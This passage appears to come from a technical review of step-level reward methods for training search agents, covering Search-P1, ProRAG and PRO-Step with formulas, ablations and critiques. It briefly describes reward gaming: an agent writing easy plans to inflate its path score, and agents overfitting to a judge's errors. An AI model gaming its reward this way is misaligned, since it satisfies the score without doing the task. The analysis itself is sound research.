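Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 51,000 trajectories from a stronger model, after which it averaged 41.6% accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Reinforcement learning with the final-answer reward raised this to 45.2%. Adding the step reward for relevance raised it to 46.6%, a gain less than half as large as the one from the final-answer reward.

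### Search-P1 and two plans

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Search-P1*, compare an attempt with two plans. The agent writes one of them before it starts searching. A stronger model writes the other in advance, knowing the right answer. An evaluator model then reads the attempt and counts the steps that the agent carried out:

$$S_{\mathrm{self}} = r_{\mathrm{plan}} \cdot \frac{n_{\mathrm{done}}}{n_{\mathrm{planned}}} \cdot \frac{n_{\mathrm{done}}}{n_{\mathrm{actions}}}, \qquad S_{\mathrm{ref}} = \frac{n_{\mathrm{covered}}}{n_{\mathrm{ref}}} \cdot \frac{n_{\mathrm{covered}}}{n_{\mathrm{actions}}}$$

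$S_{\mathrm{self}}$ measures agreement with the agent's own plan, where the agent completed $n_{\mathrm{done}}$ of $n_{\mathrm{planned}}$ steps. $S_{\mathrm{ref}}$ measures agreement with the reference plan, where the agent covered $n_{\mathrm{covered}}$ of $n_{\mathrm{ref}}$ steps, in any order. The last fraction in each formula lowers the score for unnecessary actions. The evaluator also rates the agent's plan, and this rating, $r_{\mathrm{plan}}$, ranges from 0.2 for a bad plan to 1.2 for an excellent one.

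The full reward is

$$R = 0.3 \max(S_{\mathrm{self}}, S_{\mathrm{ref}}) + 0.6\, R_{\mathrm{answer}} + 0.1\, R_{\mathrm{format}}$$

In Search-P1, a right answer gives $R_{\mathrm{answer}} = 1$, and a wrong one can earn partial credit for being close or for sound reasoning. Search-P1 uses the steps to compute one number for the whole attempt, but it doesn't give each step its own credit.

If the reference plan is to find the director and then the birthplace, attempt A covers both steps in two searches and scores 1. Attempt C covers one step in two searches and scores 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. Attempt B covers neither, but if its own plan was to look up the filming locations, it carried out that plan perfectly. Its score then depends entirely on how the evaluator rates the plan. An agent could exploit this by writing easy plans and completing them.

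Xia and colleagues tested the parts of the reward with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows average accuracy over seven question sets.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 47.3% |
| Without partial credit for wrong answers | 44.8% |
| Without the agent's own plan | 44.2% |
| Without the reference plan | 42.1% |

These differences are a better guide than the reported lead of 7.7 points over Search-R1. Search-P1's accuracy measure accepts any response that contains the reference answer. The scores given for Search-R1 are identical, on all seven datasets, to the exact-match scores that Jin and colleagues report for the same model, which suggests they were copied from that paper. If so, the comparison applies a looser rule to Search-P1, which would explain part of the lead.

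Xia and colleagues also found that the agent can overfit to the path score. With too much weight on the path, path scores improve while accuracy falls. The effect was small over the range in their detailed results, where average accuracy was 46.5% at a weight of 0.2, 47.3% at 0.3 and 46.8% at 0.4. Evaluator quality mattered more, since replacing the evaluator with the smaller Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy to 43.3%.

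### ProRAG's trained judge

Comparing documents can't show whether the agent drew a sound conclusion from them. ProRAG and PRO-Step therefore train a judge that reads each step.

To train ProRAG's judge, Wang and colleagues built search trees for 728 questions and had GPT-4o compare alternative next steps from the same point. GPT-4o chose the step with the better logic, regardless of which had led to more correct answers. This produced 8,255 preference pairs, and human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 96% of the 50 pairs they checked. The judge, which starts from the same fine-tuned model as the agent, learned to give the preferred step the higher score.

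The agent then trained on steps that the judge had scored well, taken from attempts with right answers. In the last stage it made eight new attempts at each of 10,000 questions. Each token's advantage combined the attempt's result with the judge's score for the step:

$$A = A_{\mathrm{answer}} + \beta A_{\mathrm{step}}$$

Suppose attempt C has an answer advantage of −1, and its two steps have step advantages of +1 and −1. With $\beta = 0.3$, the steps' total advantages are −0.7 and −1.3. This separates the steps more than LeTS does, but the good first step still gets a negative advantage. The table shows why a much larger $\beta$ isn't the solution. It gives average exact match over five question sets with Qwen3-8B.

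| Weight on the judge ($\beta$) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 38.3% | 40.3% | 40.7% | 39.2% | 38.5% | 38.4% |

The judge adds at most 2.4 points, and almost none of that gain remains when its weight is 0.9. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the judge's mistakes, which the agent learns to repeat when the judge is weighted heavily.

ProRAG beat Search-R1 on average, 40.7% to 38.5%, though it lost on HotpotQA, 41.4% to 42.7%. Its lead on MuSiQue, 23.5% to 20.6%, is weak evidence that step rewards help with long chains, because its agent had already reached 23.3% after initial fine-tuning, which used 109,000 MuSiQue examples and no judge. The gains from the judge were on the other question sets.

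### How PRO-Step builds its preference pairs

ProRAG's judge gives only a score. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) trains a judge that writes a reason before its verdict and checks evidence as well as logic.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct attempted each of 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue 16 times. Dropping incomplete attempts left 31,728 trajectories containing 109,664 steps. A larger model, QwQ-32B, read each trajectory along with the reference answer, then wrote a reason for each step and labelled the step good or bad. It rated 71% of the searches good, but only 46% of the final answers. It also labelled the steps that followed a bad one, because an agent can recover from a failed search by trying another.

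An 8-billion-parameter model then learned to produce the same reasons and labels without seeing the reference answer. In one example, an agent looking for Vernon Sewell mistook John Sewell for him, much as attempt C confused two men called Peter Jackson. The judge marked the step bad, and the agent kept searching until it found the right person.

To create preference pairs, Kim and colleagues ran a tree search on 5,000 questions, with up to three next steps at each point and 64 rounds per question. Each step $s$ has the value

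$$V(s) = \bar{Q}(s) + 0.3\, \hat{r}(s)$$

The judge's verdict $\hat{r}(s)$ is 1 or 0. $\bar{Q}(s)$ averages the rewards passed back from later steps, which include the F1 of final answers and the judge's verdicts on unfinished attempts. Both are multiplied by 0.9 for each step. As in ReasonRAG, DPO then trains the agent to prefer the higher-valued of two alternative next steps.

Suppose the search for filming locations leads to the right answer 80% of the time and the search for the director 75% of the time. If the judge rejects the filming search and approves the director search, they are worth 0.80 and 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.05, ignoring the discount and later verdicts. The judge's verdicts therefore reverse the ranking that final answers alone would give.

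A further filter limits this benefit. Kim and colleagues kept a pair only if the preferred step's answer score was at least 0.2 higher than the rejected one's. The scores of the two searches in the example are too close, so the filter would drop their pair. The judge can stop a lucky step from becoming the preferred response, but the agent doesn't train on pairs where a sound step is preferred over an equally successful lucky one. The filter left 15,877 pairs from 2,866 questions. Removing it produced 39,578 pairs and almost the same average exact match, 34.7% compared with 34.5% with the filter.

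### Comparing PRO-Step with other step rewards

Kim and colleagues tested several agents built on Qwen2.5-7B with the same Wikipedia passages and retriever. The table shows each agent's exact match score and training questions.

| Method | Training questions | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRO-Step | 5,000 from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA | 40.5% | 38.7% | 44.1% | 36.8% | 12.5% | 34.5% |
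| PRO-Step without the judge | the same 5,000 | 38.5% | 36.8% | 41.4% | 34.4% | 12.3% | 32.7% |
| StepSearch | 19,000 from MuSiQue | 39.2% | 38.7% | 40.4% | 33.6% | 13.8% | 33.2% |
| ReasonRAG | about 5,000 from PopQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA | 37.8% | 36.4% | 39.8% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 32.6% |
| Search-R1 | about 170,000 from Natural Questions and HotpotQA | 40.7% | 37.9% | 34.9% | 33.6% | 13.0% | 32.0% |

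PRO-Step has the highest average, but its lead over StepSearch could be due to chance (95% confidence interval: −0.3 to 3.0 points). Its leads over ReasonRAG and Search-R1 are statistically significant.

PRO-Step's largest gain is 9.2 points over Search-R1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The version without the judge is already 6.5 points ahead, so most of the gain doesn't come from the judge. PRO-Step trained on 1,000 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA and Search-R1 on none, which probably accounts for some of the difference. On MuSiQue, PRO-Step trails StepSearch by 1.3 points. Kim and colleagues attribute this to StepSearch's larger training set and its use of GPT-4o. StepSearch also trained only on questions from MuSiQue.

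The question counts don't include the 31,728 labelled trajectories used to train the judge, so PRO-Step's sample efficiency is less impressive than the comparison of 5,000 questions with 170,000 suggests.

The fairest measure of what the judge adds is the gain over the version without it, which is 1.8 points but uncertain. Average exact match was 32.7% with no judge, 34.5% with a judge weight of 0.3, 31.4% with 0.5 and 33.4% with 1. There is no obvious reason why a weight of 0.5 should do worse than either no judge or a full-weight one. Some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs, which the significance tests don't account for because they cover only variation between questions.

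There is better evidence that the judge improves the steps. QwQ-32B checked attempts at 1,500 multi-hop questions without being told which agent had made them. Of PRO-Step's attempts that reached a right answer, 26.8% had a flawed earlier step, compared with 40.3% for the version without the judge and about 33% for both Search-R1 and StepSearch. But QwQ-32B also labelled the judge's training data, so the agent may partly have learned QwQ-32B's standards. ReasonRAG, whose step values come from final answers, had the lowest rate at 21.6%, though it gave fewer right answers and the difference from PRO-Step wasn't significant.

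The method's results depend heavily on the starting model. With Llama 3.1 8B, PRO-Step reached only 18.9% on HotpotQA, while R3-RAG reached 45.6% with a model of the same family and size, though in a different set-up. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on the pairs alone gave an average of 12.4%. Fine-tuning the model first on the larger agent's trajectories raised this to 31.0%.

### Label errors and the cost of judging

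A trained judge depends on the quality of its labels. Kim and colleagues checked QwQ-32B's labels for 50 trajectories by hand and agreed on 84% of the steps. They also had Claude Opus 4.7 label 500 steps by the same rules, and it agreed with QwQ-32B on 81%. Kappa was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for steps that contained reasoning alone. The moderate agreement on searches matters much more than the poor agreement on reasoning-only steps, because searches make up 71% of the judge's training data and reasoning-only steps make up 0.5%.

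The judge still has an advantage over general step judges. Kim and colleagues sampled 128 attempts per question and used each judge's scores to weight a vote among the answers. On HotpotQA, voting weighted by their judge reached an F1 of 59.5, compared with 54.6 for a simple majority vote and 53.9 for voting weighted by VersaPRM, a judge trained on several subjects but not on retrieval. When VersaPRM or a mathematics judge picked a single best attempt, F1 fell as the number of candidates grew, probably because both judges gave high scores to plausible reasoning that the documents didn't support.

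The methods also differ in when they use a judge. LeTS needs no judge, and StepSearch used GPT-4o only to prepare its data. Search-P1 made about 1.9 model calls for each of 90,000 questions to write its reference plans. Its evaluator must also read every attempt during training, 16 per question for the 7-billion-parameter model. R3-RAG needs a relevance rating for every search. ProRAG and PRO-Step use a large model to label a limited sample, then run a smaller judge many times. None of these agents needs the judge after training.

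A judge that writes reasons takes more compute to run than one that only gives a score, and the reasons are hard to reuse. Kim and colleagues took 1,456 questions that the agent had failed, added the judge's criticism to the prompt, and had the original model try again from the last sound step. They then added pairs made from the new attempts to the training data. The agent's accuracy at distinguishing preferred from rejected steps in the pairs rose from 81% to 91%, but its average exact match fell from 34.5% to 23.8%.

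The new attempts were full of comments on the criticism, such as explanations of why the previous step was wrong. The agent learned to write this way, but it receives no criticism when it answers a real question. Filtering by answer score couldn't catch the problem because the new attempts often ended in good answers.

### A step that is right from memory

Suppose an agent already knows that Peter Jackson directed the film and searches only for his birthplace. PRO-Step's labelling rules count a claim that isn't in the documents as a hallucination, even if it is true. The step could still pass because its query is specific and finds the right page. But an agent that answers "New Zealand" from memory without searching breaks a rule that requires a successful search before the answer. Kim and colleagues consider pressure to search an advantage.

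The rules also reject an answer that contradicts the documents. If a page wrongly gives Jackson's birthplace as Australia, an agent that ignores it and answers "New Zealand" should get a bad label. QwQ-32B might not give that label, because it is given the reference answer. The smaller judge is not, and it has the same bias towards documents as the faithfulness judges described earlier.

The final answer's larger weight limits the damage. A right answer from memory at the first step is worth 0.9 after the discount, and the judge adds nothing. A search that leads to a right answer at the second step with probability $p$ is worth about $0.81p + 0.3$, so it ranks higher if $p$ is above 74%. Without the judge, it would never rank higher. The filter then drops the pair because searching didn't produce better answers, so training loses an example of relying on memory but doesn't add one of needless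 searching. Kim and colleagues didn't test the agent with false documents, so the effect on how it handles knowledge conflicts is unknown.

The other methods also tend to favour searching. StepSearch would give no credit for the film's page if the agent didn't need to fetch it, and ProRAG's format bonus discourages skipping retrieval. Search-P1 is more flexible because it uses the higher of its two plan scores. An agent that plans and runs a single search for Jackson's birthplace can get full marks for its path, provided the evaluator accepts that it already knew the director.
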